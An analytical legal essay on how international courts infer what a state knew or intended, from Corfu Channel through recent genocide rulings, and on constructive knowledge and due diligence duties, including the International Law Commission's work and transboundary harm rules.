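Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, points out that debates about these cases confuse the standard of proof with the rule of inference. The standard of proof is how certain the judges must be, while the rule of inference determines what a chain of circumstantial evidence must look like before it can make them certain.

In the Bosnia judgment, the Court said at paragraph 373 that a pattern of conduct proves an intent to destroy a group only if it could point to nothing else. Read literally, this would rule out almost any inference, because somebody can always think of another explanation. In Croatia's case against Serbia, decided in 2015, the Court therefore explained at paragraph 148 that it had meant "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn". Judge Ečer had proposed a very similar test in 1949, when he asked for the only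 rational conclusion.

Croatia still lost. The judges accepted that Serb forces had killed and abused many Croats, but thought this was consistent with a plan to drive them out. They added at paragraph 437 that Croatia had not shown that the perpetrators used their opportunities to destroy a substantial part of the group. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), published a few months before the next genocide judgment, described these rules as "structurally designed to make genocide findings institutionally rare".

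The International Court of Justice delivered that judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, on 19 November 2026. By nine votes to six, the Court found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017. It was the Court's first finding that a state had itself committed genocide, and it was based on inference. The judges considered the background of discrimination and hate speech, the selective targeting of Rohingya villages, the sexual violence and attacks on children, and the scale and organisation of the operations (paragraphs 398 to 437). They then asked whether anything else explained the conduct (paragraphs 444 to 468).

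Myanmar said it had been fighting insurgents. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), the Court accepted that insurgents had attacked police and army posts but found that many features of the operations did not fit a counter-insurgency. The six dissenters thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation for the operations. Mark Kersten notes in *What the ICJ's ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (Justice in Conflict, 2026) that the majority also refused to treat Myanmar's unused opportunities to kill as ruling out genocidal intent. Croatia had lost its case partly because of that kind of reasoning.

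The dissenters accused the majority of keeping the old test in form but undermining it in practice. Milanovic, in the first part of his analysis on EJIL: Talk!, *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), partly agrees with this as a description. He finds that the Court kept the strict test but assessed the evidence substantially more flexibly than before, and he regards that as legitimate on the whole.

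The majority and the dissenters did agree on one clarification that is useful well beyond genocide cases. Klamberg (2026) writes in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that the intent to destroy must be the only reasonable inference, but it need not be the only intent. A rival explanation therefore defeats an inference only if the evidence supports it and it excludes the fact in dispute. Several of the excuses offered for Albania's silence do not exclude knowledge of the mines. A new government with no experts in international law might well have neglected to hold an inquiry, but it could still have known about them. The explanation that the look-outs slept at night is a better answer, because if they saw nothing, they had nothing to report.

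The Myanmar judgment may help future claimants who have to prove knowledge, though probably not by much. The Court was inferring what a state's own soldiers intended from what those soldiers did, whereas a claimant in Britain's position has to infer what a government knew about someone else's acts.

### When the victim supplies the information

A government can also write to a neighbour that it suspects of overlooking something. From 2014, Ukraine sent Russia diplomatic notes about people in Russia who were allegedly paying for terrorism in eastern Ukraine. A 1999 treaty on terrorist financing obliges a state to investigate when it receives information that a suspected financier may be on its territory.

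In its judgment of 31 January 2024 the Court held, at paragraphs 103 to 111, that this duty to investigate has a relatively low threshold. The information a state receives can be general, because an investigation is meant to establish the details, but the state need not investigate unsubstantiated allegations. Some of Ukraine's notes gave names, accounts and bank card numbers. Russia eventually replied that some of these people did not exist or could not be found. The Court thought Russia should at least have told Ukraine what further information it needed, and found a violation by 13 votes to 2. The treaty sets a higher threshold for freezing funds, and the same notes did not contain enough information to meet it.

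Ukraine had to prove only that Russia had received the notes and done too little in response, not that Russia knew of any terrorist financing. Ukraine had copies of the notes. But this low threshold comes from the treaty's wording, and the Court did not say that every warning from another state has the same effect.

### What made an inference succeed

| Case | What the claimant wanted the Court to infer | Result | What mattered most |
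|---|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel, 1949 | Albania knew of the minefield | Accepted | A guarded strait, work close to the shore, silence afterwards |
| Nicaragua, 1986 | The government was behind the arms traffic | Rejected | Hidden traffic that better-equipped states also failed to stop |
| Congo v. Uganda, 2005 | Zaire tolerated the rebels | Rejected | Mountains, distance and hardly any state presence |
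| Bosnia v. Serbia, 2007 | Belgrade knew of the decision to kill | Rejected | A late, secret decision and a very grave charge |
| Bosnia v. Serbia, 2007 | Belgrade was aware of a serious risk | Accepted | Close ties to the army and earlier warnings |
| Croatia v. Serbia, 2015 | Serb forces intended to destroy the group | Rejected | Expulsion explained the same conduct |
| The Gambia v. Myanmar, 2026 | Myanmar's forces intended to destroy the group | Accepted | Targeting and scale that counter-insurgency did not explain |

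Seven findings are too few to establish a formula, and the judges were not always inferring the same kind of fact. But in each successful inference, the state's own people were close to the events, whether as look-outs above the strait, leaders who paid and supplied an army, or soldiers in the villages. Where the state had nobody at the scene, the claimant had little evidence from which to infer knowledge. This closeness has to be physical or organisational, and a border alone does not establish it.

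Surveillance can help either side. Albania's boasts about its vigilance counted against it because it was watching the place where the mines lay. In the Nicaragua case, the accuser had been watching, and its failure to produce solid evidence weakened the accusation.

Conduct suggesting that a state knew seems to have supported findings that rested mainly on other evidence. Albania's silence after the explosions would hardly have been enough if its look-outs had been 50 kilometres away. Weak capacity is more ambiguous than the Court sometimes allowed. A government without radar may not know what is crossing its border, but it may well know and simply have no soldiers to send. Poverty is a good defence for not knowing only when it limited what the state could see.

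### Whether secrecy should count against a state

Bosnia thought the best evidence about Serbia's role was in the minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, which directed the Yugoslav army. Serbia had given the minutes to the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which let it black out parts of the public version on national security grounds. Bosnia asked the International Court of Justice to obtain the full text, but the Court declined. Bosnia then argued that Serbia should bear the burden of proof, at least on whether the acts were attributable to it. The Court rejected this too, at paragraphs 204 to 206, saying that Bosnia had plenty of other material, especially from the tribunal. The Court noted Bosnia's suggestion that it was free to draw its own conclusions, but did not say whether it had drawn any.

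A court draws an adverse inference when it assumes that a party is withholding a document because it would hurt that party's case. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh dissented in 2007 partly because the Court had neither demanded the minutes nor drawn an adverse inference. He thought the Court's past practice required it to shift the burden of proof or at least draw inferences more freely. *The International Court of Justice's Treatment of Circumstantial Evidence and Adverse Inferences* (2012), by Michael Scharf and Margaux Day, contrasts the help that Britain received in 1949 with the Court's refusal to help Bosnia in seemingly similar circumstances.

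The main argument for a firmer rule is that a government will withhold a damaging document if it loses nothing by doing so. In April 2007 Marlise Simons reported in the *New York Times* that, according to people involved, Serbia had sought secrecy from the tribunal to keep the archive out of Bosnia's lawsuit. Human rights courts already go further. When someone dies in custody, the European Court of Human Rights presumes that the state is responsible unless it gives a convincing explanation, because only the authorities know what happened.

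However, governments keep military papers secret for many reasons, and a refusal to produce them does not reveal what they contain. The Court drew no conclusion in 1949 when Britain withheld its naval orders, so its past practice supports Al-Khasawneh less than he suggested. In Croatia's case, it again declined to reverse the burden of proof (paragraphs 172 to 176), although Croatia argued that Serbia was better placed to explain events in areas Serbia had controlled. Requiring a state to prove that it did not know something would also be harsh, because ignorance is rarely documented.

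The disagreement narrows once we separate the burden of proof from the weight of evidence. An article on the legal website Just Security about Myanmar's arguments explains that evidence supporting an inference does not oblige the accused state to disprove anything. The state can make a tactical choice to offer no explanation, but it then runs a higher risk of losing. The Myanmar judgment also separates the two issues. It deals with the burden of proof at paragraph 79 and with Myanmar's non-co-operation, as a matter of evidential weight, at paragraphs 128 to 131.

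A court should draw an adverse inference only if it has formally requested documents, the state has refused, and other evidence already points to a particular fact that the documents should confirm or disprove. Bosnia's argument failed the first condition because the Court never requested the minutes. That omission was the weakest part of the judgment, since the judges could have examined the minutes in private. It is less clear whether the minutes would have changed the result. They might have shown how far Belgrade paid for and directed the Bosnian Serb army, but they are less likely to have recorded a decision to kill that others took within a few days in July 1995.

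The Court has shifted the burden of proof at least once in a dispute of this kind. In its 2022 judgment on the reparations Uganda owed Congo, it held (para. 78) that Uganda had to show that its failures as an occupier had not caused a given injury in Ituri. But the Court had already found Uganda responsible, and the shift concerned the cause of the damage, so the ruling offers little help to a claimant who still has to prove that a government knew.

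## Actual knowledge and "should have known"

If nobody working for the Albanian government knew about the mines until *Saumarez* hit one, as the government claimed, Albania's responsibility would depend on how much the law requires a state to know. Lawyers have several terms for the possible standards and often use them loosely, which accounts for some of the disagreement about what the Court decided in 1949.

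### Four versions of the same night

The look-outs above the strait are a convenient example because we can imagine them acting differently on the night of the minelaying while every other fact stays the same.

If Albanian look-outs see a ship laying mines, Albania has actual knowledge, because the look-outs are organs of the state. This is true whether a court learns what they saw from a logbook or infers it from the position of the look-out post. Inference is only a way of proving that a state knew, so a finding based on circumstantial evidence can still be a finding of actual knowledge.

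If the look-outs are asleep and nobody in the Albanian state knows about the minelaying, a court can hold Albania responsible for its ignorance only if the law accepts constructive knowledge. The court must then find that Albania failed to do something it should have done, such as keeping its guards awake, and that doing it would have revealed the mines in time. A guard who sleeps on a night of thick fog is as negligent as one who sleeps on a clear night, but the court could not make the second finding in his case, because he would not have seen the ships even if he had been awake.

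If look-outs were ordered to look away, the reason for the order bears on what the government knew. If the government gave the order because it had agreed to the minelaying, it already knew about it. If it suspected minelaying and did not want its suspicion confirmed, it was wilfully blind. But if it only wanted to prevent another shooting like the one in May, which is how Ečer understood the order to Captain Shtino, it had neither actual knowledge nor wilful blindness.

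Courts in several countries treat wilful blindness as knowledge under strict conditions. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), the US Supreme Court borrowed the idea from criminal law for a patent case. It required a defendant to have believed that a fact was highly probable and to have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The International Court of Justice has not adopted a comparable test for states.

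The hardest case is one in which Albania never posted any look-outs, so no guard could have been negligent. A court could then say that Albania should have known only if it should have posted look-outs, which depends on how exposed the place was and what the country could afford.

| What the look-outs did | If only actual knowledge counts | If "should have known" is enough | Under strict liability |
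|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the mines | Responsible, if there was time to warn | Responsible, if there was time to warn | Responsible |
| Slept at their posts | Not responsible | Responsible, if a guard who was awake would have seen the ships in time | Responsible |
| Looked away because the government suspected minelaying | Responsible only if wilful blindness counts as knowledge | Responsible, if they would otherwise have seen the ships in time | Responsible |
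| Were never posted | Not responsible | Responsible only if Albania should have posted them and they would have seen the ships in time | Responsible |

Under strict liability, a state is responsible for harm regardless of what it knew or how careful it was. Albania would have to pay even if a submarine had laid the mines without being detected by an excellent coastguard. The judges in 1949 called this "objective" responsibility, or responsibility based on risk.

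The table has no column for presumed knowledge because it is a rule about proof. Under this rule, a court assumes that Albania knew, and Albania has to prove that it did not. Proof that its look-outs were asleep would clear Albania if the court required actual knowledge, but would establish its negligence if constructive knowledge were enough.

The early American comment on the judgment, *Corfu Channel Case*, attributed the verdict to a presumption that a state knows what happens in its territory and waters. Winiarski similarly thought that saying Albania knew of mines laid by an unknown party amounted to presuming knowledge from sovereignty over the place. The majority had expressly ruled out such a presumption when it held that control of territory does not shift the burden of proof. Ečer relied on the opposite presumption, that states act lawfully, and denied that one presumption could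 defeat another.

The choice between these tests affects how governments behave. If only actual knowledge counts, a government can avoid liability by not monitoring its territory. A rule against wilful blindness helps only where the government already suspected something. Constructive knowledge removes the advantage of ignorance, but judges must then decide how many guards a poor country should have employed, after a disaster has made it obvious where they were needed. Strict liability avoids that difficulty by making every state liable for harm that strangers cause on its territory, regardless of what the state knew or could have known.

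### What the Court wrote about knowledge

Lawyers arguing for the wider test most often quote the phrase "necessarily knew, or ought to have known", which the International Court of Justice used when rejecting an argument. The Court held that a state's control over its territory does not show that the state knew or ought to have known of an unlawful act, and does not make the state responsible "by itself and apart from other circumstances".

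The argument for finding constructive knowledge in this passage is that the Court had no reason to mention what a state ought to have known unless it mattered. If control alone cannot show that a state ought to have known, perhaps it can when combined with other circumstances, such as a guarded coast and a history of incidents. A state in that position would be responsible even without proof that it knew.

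This reading is possible, but the passage is weak evidence for it. Suppose a judge says that living next door to a burglary does not prove that a man took part in it or ought to have noticed it. The judge has not thereby decided that failing to notice a burglary is an offence. Similarly, the Court may simply have been rejecting both versions of the argument.

The French version adds to the doubt. In the French text of his opinion, Badawi Pasha quotes the phrase as *a nécessairement connu ou dû connaître*. In everyday French, *a dû connaître* usually means "must have known", a conclusion about a fact. French lawyers also use it for "ought to have known", which is its meaning in the English version. An argument that depends on three or four English words is weaker when the French words can mean something else.

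The rest of the judgment is about actual knowledge, from the word "knowingly" in the general principle to the finding that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. A remark that lawyers quote much less often may be the clearest statement of this. The Court said that the duty to notify shipping depended on Albania "having obtained knowledge of that fact in sufficient time". It was asking when Albania learned of the mines, rather than when Albania should have learned of them, as a court applying constructive knowledge would have done.

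Britain had also argued its case largely in terms of knowledge. In its final submissions, it asked the Court to find Albania responsible for an unnotified minefield "of which it had knowledge". According to Badawi Pasha, British counsel formally declared that Albania was not responsible unless it knew. But Britain had not been entirely consistent. Azevedo records that it also invoked the doctrine of risk, and Ečer complained that in its opening speech it drew legal conclusions from the mere location of the mines.

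The Court was free to go further than Britain had asked. Winiarski pointed out that the question before it was a general one about responsibility. He added, citing the Court's predecessor in the Free Zones case, that a court need not choose between the parties' interpretations of the law. But once the majority had found that Albania knew, it did not need to decide whether negligence would have been enough.

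The way the majority reached its finding gives better support for the wider reading. The naval experts concluded that guards keeping a normal look-out must have noticed the minelaying. On its own, that shows only what Albania should have known. The majority inferred actual knowledge by relying on a close watch that Albania's witnesses denied. A critic can therefore fairly say that the majority judged Albania by what guards would have noticed, even though it may not have had those guards, which in practice comes close to constructive knowledge.

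The majority still did not state a "should have known" rule. A court that infers actual knowledge from doubtful evidence may have made a mistake about the facts, but it has not changed the legal test. The 1949 judgment is therefore good authority for holding a state responsible when it actually knew, but a lawyer who argues that a state should have known needs another source for the rule. The judgment is not authority against the wider test either, because the majority never had to consider a state that was ignorant through its own fault.

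### What the judges thought about fault

In their separate opinions, several judges considered a state that should have known of a danger but did not. Eleven judges held Albania responsible but only ten accepted that it knew about the mines, so at least one, most likely Azevedo, must have held it responsible without finding that it knew. Krylov also complained that some of his colleagues based Albania's responsibility on its lack of vigilance, while the majority insisted that Albania had been especially vigilant.

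Azevedo did not see any contradiction there. He treated a good watch as evidence that Albania knew of the mines and, if that evidence fell short, a bad watch as evidence that it was negligent. He argued that a claim for money did not require a finding of bad faith, so the Court should go on to ask whether Albania should or could have known of the mines. He concluded that Albania was responsible and that it had only strengthened the case against itself by insisting that its watch was feeble.

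A small country may keep a watch that is reasonable for its resources and still miss something. Krylov noted that mines can be laid secretly however well a state organises its coastguard, especially in peacetime, when the guards are not on constant alert. He found no culpable negligence in Albania's arrangements.

This reflected a disagreement about whether states have any general duty to keep watch. The Chilean judge Alvarez (1949), in *Individual Opinion by Judge Alvarez*, held that every state must exercise proper vigilance in its territory. Winiarski put the duty somewhat more narrowly. He thought a state must take the necessary steps to prevent unlawful acts and to find and punish those responsible. He relied on several older authorities, including an American counterfeiting case of 1887 and the opinion of jurists whom the League of Nations consulted after an earlier dispute over Corfu.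 These authorities support a duty of reasonable prevention, but the passages he quoted do not discuss what a state should know.

Badawi Pasha replied that a general obligation of vigilance "does not exist and cannot exist". Krylov also doubted that a coastal state had to prevent minelaying in its waters, but he accepted that a state must be at least at fault to be responsible, which allowed for responsibility through negligence in other cases. Ečer went further and wanted the Court to state expressly that state responsibility requires either intent or fault, but the majority did not include such a sentence.

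Even the judges who accepted a duty of vigilance did not think it was the same everywhere. Alvarez excluded uninhabited areas and said that the duty varies with geography and with the state's own interests and means. His example was the long coasts of the Americas, which neither the United States nor many Latin American countries could watch effectively from end to end. This version is much less harsh on poor countries than Badawi Pasha feared, but it is harder to apply. He objected that nobody could judge Albania's watch without knowing its resources and organisation at the time.

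Denta Point, the headland nearest the mines, shows how difficult this judgment can be. Azevedo blamed Albania for not putting look-outs in the most suitable places when it organised its coastal defences in about May 1946. The Court's experts had landed at Denta Point from the sea, and he thought this refuted Albania's excuse for leaving it unguarded. Badawi Pasha described the headland as accessible only from the sea, with no means of communicating with Saranda. Albania was also watching mainly for Greek raiders, so the best look-out posts for that purpose were not necessarily the best for spotting minelayers. Azevedo's criticism therefore seems to rely a good deal on hindsight.

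Azevedo's argument about Albania's guns was stronger. A surprise attack can excuse a state if it was both unforeseeable and unavoidable. He accepted that the minelaying might have been unforeseeable, but pointed out that the battery that had fired towards the British cruisers in May could also have driven off the minelayers. This assumes that someone would have spotted them in time, which again depends on how good the watch was.

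The judges also disagreed about the significance of Albania's public claims. Winiarski found it unacceptable for a government to exaggerate its rights over its waters, to the point of denying passage to foreign ships, while neglecting the basic security of the shipping lane. He thought Albania could have kept a better watch even with its limited means. Badawi Pasha answered that only international law can fix the extent of a duty, and that a state cannot enlarge it by boasting. He is probably right about the duty itself. But when a government forbids others to use a channel and says it is guarding it, foreign captains have more reason to rely on its watch, and a court can fairly consider that when deciding how much care was reasonable.

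The judges also disagreed about the burden of proof. Alvarez thought that, where a state has local authorities, the law should treat it as "having known, or as having a duty to have known" of harmful acts. A state that claimed to be unaware of them would have to prove it, for instance by showing that a submarine was involved and that watching would have been useless. He denied that this was a presumption and called it a consequence of sovereignty. In practice it works just like a rebuttable presumption, and it conflicts with the majority's ruling on who must prove knowledge.

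Azevedo reached a similar conclusion through private law. He compared a state to someone who has taken charge of another person's goods and must answer for damage unless he can show that a stranger, the owner or an irresistible event caused it. He also cited an Italian judgment of 1906 that held the state responsible for defective navigation lights. Neither comparison fits very well. Albania had not taken charge of the British ships, and a state that installs a light has given sailors something to rely on.

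Later lawyers can most easily find support for the wider test in Alvarez's opinion, but it is weak evidence of what the law was in 1949. He believed that the Court should create new rules for a new era, presented his principles as guidance for a restatement, and said that he was not applying them to the dispute. Although he wrote that he agreed with the judgment, nothing in the majority's text shows that the other judges shared his views.

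None of these judges' six opinions based Albania's responsibility on strict liability. Krylov and Badawi Pasha rejected it outright, Ečer's proposed sentence would have excluded it, and Azevedo said there was no need to speak of risk when presumed fault was enough. The practical dispute in 1949 was therefore about negligence.

Badawi Pasha was one of two dissenters who also raised problems that a rule based on negligence has to solve. He noted that even if Albania had failed in a duty to keep watch, Britain would still have to show that this failure caused the explosions. For example, a sleeping guard causes the loss of a ship only if, awake, he would have seen the minelayers, understood what they were doing and got a report to someone who could warn shipping.

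Ečer observed that responsibility for failing to warn "naturally implies cognizance", since nobody can pass on information they do not have. This suggests that constructive knowledge involves a different wrong, not just a lower standard for the same one. A state that knows of the mines and stays silent breaks a duty to warn, while one that only should have known is at fault for failing earlier to keep a proper watch. Alvarez blurred this distinction by saying that a state that failed to notify others could commit the same grave wrong whether it knew or merely had a duty to know. It seems wrong to put a government whose guards fell asleep in the same category as one that watched ships sail into a minefield and said nothing, even if both should pay compensation.

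### Where the wider test came from

The idea that a government cannot always plead ignorance is older than the 1949 judgment. In 1871 Britain and the United States agreed on rules for arbitrating American claims about the *Alabama*, a warship built in England for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. The rules required a neutral government to use due diligence to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from fitting out a ship that it had "reasonable ground to believe" was meant for war against a friendly state. Under such a rule, a government with plenty of warning signs could not escape responsibility by saying that no official had concluded the ship was meant for war.

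A Hague convention of 1907 on neutrality at sea kept a similar test. Alvarez took from the same convention the principle that a state need not be more vigilant than its means allow. But these rules applied to neutrals in wartime. They show that states were willing to accept an objective test for a particular danger, not that they accepted one for every danger on their territory.

The modern "should have known" wording comes largely from cases other than Corfu Channel. Human rights courts ask whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a threat to someone's life, as the European Court of Human Rights did in Osman v. United Kingdom (1998). The 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia used similar wording, "should normally have learned", for the duty to prevent genocide.

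Scholars have since helped to generalize these separate rules. Samantha Besson's lectures on due diligence at the Hague Academy of International Law tie a state's obligations to the harm it could reasonably have foreseen, even if it did not foresee it. Leonhard Kreuzer accepts constructive knowledge in his work on preventing harm in cyberspace, where states disagree about the test. A study group of the International Law Association, a private body of international lawyers, published reports on due diligence in 2014 and 2016 that treated reasonableness as the common element across fields.

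The use of similar wording in fields that have little else in common is an argument for a general rule. If a government must look out for threats to its own citizens, it seems odd to let it ignore an obvious threat to its neighbour's citizens. But each of these fields has its own reasons for the test. Police have legal powers over the people they protect and those who threaten them, and the states that joined the Genocide Convention expressly promised to prevent genocide. A general duty to neighbours needs evidence that states accept it as law, not just agreement among scholars.

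Oyarzábal (2026), an Argentine member of the International Law Commission, warns in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* that lawyers will distort rules if they move them from one field into general law without an explicit method of comparison. He adds that the International Law Association ended its study group because it had no workable method for comparing fields.

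### The International Law Commission's project

The International Law Commission, a body of 34 lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify and develop international law, is now working on due diligence. According to its official guide to the project, *Due diligence in international law* (2026), a working group recommended the topic in 2024. The Commission took it up on 30 May 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand lawyer, as Special Rapporteur, the member who prepares the reports on a topic. The General Assembly took note of the decision that December.

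Her first report, A/CN.4/792 of March 2026, is introductory. It surveys material on due diligence from the late nineteenth century onwards, reviews earlier work by the Commission and other bodies, and lists questions for later reports, including the legal character, scope and content of due diligence obligations. It also discusses what form the final product might take. The Commission has no final text and has not decided whether a state is responsible for what it should have known.

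When the Commission discussed the report in July 2026, Oyarzábal asked for a "more robust analysis" of the "ought to have known" standard. He argued that due diligence has always involved more than reacting to actual notice, because people also expect a good government to look for dangers. He thought technology raises the standard of what a state should know, but he wanted the Commission to take each state's capacity into account without making the standard completely relative.

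These two wishes are compatible, but together they make the test rather demanding for rich countries. A state that can monitor its coast by satellite has less excuse for missing a minelayer than Albania had in 1946. But being able to monitor the coast does not mean the state should have been watching a particular stretch of it on a particular night, so courts would still have to decide what a reasonable government looks for.

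Oyarzábal also pointed out that due diligence grew out of ideas of fault and negligence, which the Commission later left out of its general rules on state responsibility. Under those rules, completed in 2001, whether a breach requires intent, knowledge or carelessness depends on the obligation in question. They therefore have no place for the general sentence about intent or fault that Ečer wanted in 1949.

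How much a state has to know may therefore depend on the duty. A duty to warn of a known danger requires actual knowledge, while a duty to keep reasonable watch is of little use unless a state can breach it without knowing what it missed. Both duties may exist together. Much of the argument over the 1949 judgment assumes that one of the two tests must be right for all of international law. The Commission could help a lot by saying which test applies to which duty.

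In *International Law Commission*, a page on her website, Ridings gave 26 October 2026 as the date when the General Assembly's Sixth Committee, where governments debate legal questions and the Commission's annual report, would start discussing the first report. Governments have also been asked for examples of their practice to help with her second report. The most useful examples would be cases in which a government accepted responsibility for a danger it had failed to notice. These may be hard to find, because a government that missed a danger usually offers its ignorance as a defence.

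## Knowing of a risk, and the duty to find out

A court that asks whether a government knew about a danger must also decide what the government needed to know. Albanian officials could have known that mines lay off Saranda, that a ship was laying them, that somebody nearby was storing explosives, or only that ships sometimes hit mines. Lawyers call all of these "knowledge", although a government can know one without knowing the others.

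### Four things a state can know

| What the state knows | An example from the Albanian coast |
|---|---|
| A hazard exists at a particular place | Mines lie in the channel off Saranda |
| An unlawful act is under way | A foreign ship is laying mines there tonight |
| An activity is dangerous | A salvage firm keeps old naval mines in a shed near the Greek border |
| Harm of some kind is possible | Mines left over from the war sometimes sink ships |

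A fisherman who snags a mine can report the hazard to the coastguard, but he cannot say who laid it. Guards who see a ship dropping things overboard know that something is going on, but they may not know where the mines ended up. A government can know that a salvage firm poses a danger even though the firm has broken no rule of international law and nothing has gone wrong. But a government that knows only that mines sometimes sink ships knows almost nothing about its own waters. If such general knowledge were enough to put a government on notice, every government would always be on notice of every danger.

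In the Corfu judgment, the Court held that Albania had a duty to warn ships about a minefield that was already there. Most of the evidence concerned the minelaying, because that was what guards could have seen, but Albania would have owed the same duty if it had found the mines a week later and never learned who laid them. The Court's broader principle is that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that infringe other states' rights. This principle fits the salvage firm badly, because storing explosives on one's own land infringes nobody's rights unless they go off. Lawyers rely on a different body of rules for dangerous but lawful activities.

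### Lawful activities that carry a risk

The fullest statement of those rules is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). According to the status page for the Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015), governments have not turned the articles into a treaty. The articles are therefore not binding by themselves, but international courts and governments use them as evidence of what customary law requires.

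The articles apply to activities that international law does not prohibit but that carry a risk of significant harm in another state. The state whose territory or jurisdiction the risk comes from, called the state of origin, must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk. Significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious, and its effect on things like health, property or farming must be measurable. A neighbouring state can demand precautions under these rules without having to argue that the activity is illegal, but it cannot veto the activity.

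The International Law Commission defines risk objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known at the time. A factory may therefore pose a risk even if its owner sincerely believes it is safe, or if the government has never thought about it. An accident does not prove that there was a risk beforehand if no informed observer could have foreseen it. The state of origin is not responsible for unforeseeable consequences.

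The assessment of an activity's risk can also change while the activity stays the same. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous, and adds that new scientific knowledge might reveal a weakness in a structure that everyone had trusted. A government must therefore keep checking the reservoir after it opens.

In its commentary on the duty to prevent harm, the Commission wrote that the state "must know or should have known" that the activity carries a risk of significant harm. Constructive knowledge of a risk is much less to ask of a government than constructive knowledge of an event. Officials can be expected to know that a chlorine plant depends on its valves, even though they can't be expected to know when a particular valve will fail.

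The Commission added that a state must take continuing steps to identify risky activities. It reasoned partly from the requirement that the state authorise such activities in advance, since a government cannot license an activity it does not know about. It also quoted the Corfu judgment's passage about a state not "knowingly" allowing harmful use of its territory. That passage gives the duty little support, because a rule about what a state knowingly allows does not require it to look for risks it is unaware of.

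The state need not assess every activity on its territory, and the Commission suggests looking for signs such as hazardous substances, the type of energy a plant uses, or a site close to the border. The state must set up and apply a regulatory framework, including suitable monitoring, but it does not have to run private plants itself. Companies normally carry out their own risk assessments, but the Commission presumes that the state will appoint an authority to evaluate them and will accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. A government therefore could not easily excuse itself by saying that the company had assured its inspectors that the plant was safe.

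The Commission found a rare case of a government admitting that it had fallen short of a duty like this. In 1986 a fire at a warehouse of the Swiss company Sandoz sent toxic chemicals down the Rhine into Germany. According to the Commission, the Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry. Nobody suggested that Swiss officials had known a fire was coming. For this account, the Commission relied on newspaper reports and a journal article, and no court ruled on the matter.

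### Weighing probability against severity

A state cannot take precautions against everything that might go wrong, so the International Law Commission's articles set a threshold based on the combined effect of how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. The articles cover a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster, but not a very low probability of harm that is merely significant.

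Suppose that three businesses stand on the bank of a river, just upstream of a border.

| Business | Yearly chance of an accident | Damage across the border | Average damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dye works | 2 in 5 | £5 million to a fishery | £2 million |
| Chemical store | 1 in 10,000 | £50 billion, from poisoning a city's water | £5 million |
| Paint workshop | 1 in 10,000 | £5 million to a fishery | £500 |

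The dye works and the chemical store both fall under the rules, and the paint workshop almost certainly does not. The store will probably never have an accident, but its expected damage is greater than that of a works that spills dye every two or three years.

The Commission gives no formula, and multiplying the two numbers is only one way to combine them. A government has good reason to worry about the chemical store even more than the average indicates, because money can't make up for deaths as it can for damage to a fishery. The Commission calls such activities ultrahazardous and expects much greater care in regulating them.

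The example also shows why severe risks are hard to know about. If the dye works is dangerous, officials will find out within a few years. But suppose the chemical store has operated for 30 years without a fire. That record would be nearly certain if the yearly chance of a fire were 1 in 10,000. It would still have about a 74 per cent chance of occurring if the yearly chance were 1 in 100, even though the store would then do £500 million of damage in an average year. The record is therefore weak evidence of which kind of store officials have. A look-out at Saranda could learn about minelayers by keeping watch, but somebody has to study the chemical store to learn how dangerous it is.

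### Why a rule without a duty to look rewards ignorance

The advantage of ignorance is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an inspection of another plant near the border would cost £1 million and have a 1 in 10 chance of finding a defect that would cost £30 million to repair. If nobody repairs it, the defect has a 1 in 5 chance of causing an accident that would cost the neighbouring country £400 million. For simplicity, assume the government pays for repairs.

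Inspecting the plant costs the government £4 million on average, including any repairs. Not inspecting it costs the neighbour £8 million on average, so the two countries together are better off with the inspection. But if the government is liable only for risks it actually knew about, it saves £4 million by never inspecting, because it owes nothing when the accident happens. If it had to compensate the neighbour for accidents that a reasonable inspection would have prevented, not inspecting would cost it £8 million on average, so it would inspect.

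A rule against wilful blindness would not help, because officials who have never thought about the plant do not suspect a risk. When accidents are rare, they will stay ignorant if they do nothing.

On these assumptions, the inspection would be a waste of money if it cost £20 million, and a duty of *reasonable* inquiry should not require it. Such a duty gives governments a reason to inspect where it is worthwhile, but need not oblige them to inspect every workshop in the country.

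### What the Court has required states to find out

The International Court of Justice first dealt with these questions at length in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over two pulp mills on the river between them. A Spanish company planned one mill and a Finnish company built the other, both on the Uruguayan side. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised the mills without following the procedure in a 1975 treaty on the river, and that they would pollute the water.

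The International Court of Justice (2010) traced the duty to prevent harm back to its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment. It quoted the passage that forbids a state to knowingly allow harmful use of its territory, and continued that a state is "thus obliged to use all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities that significantly damage another state's environment (para. 101). Despite the "thus", the second duty does not follow from the first, because it requires a state to make an effort whether or not it knows of the harm. The newer rule is sensible, but its real support comes from decades of environmental treaties and declarations.

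The Court added two more specific duties. At paragraph 197 it held that a state must pass suitable laws, enforce them vigilantly, and supervise private operators, for example by monitoring what they do. It was applying the 1975 treaty, but it has since repeated much of the passage as part of general law. At paragraphs 204 and 205 it held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment, a study of a project's likely effects, where an industrial project risks significant harm across a border. A state that skips the study has not exercised due diligence. The study must come before the project starts, and the state must then monitor the effects, where necessary, for as long as the project lasts.

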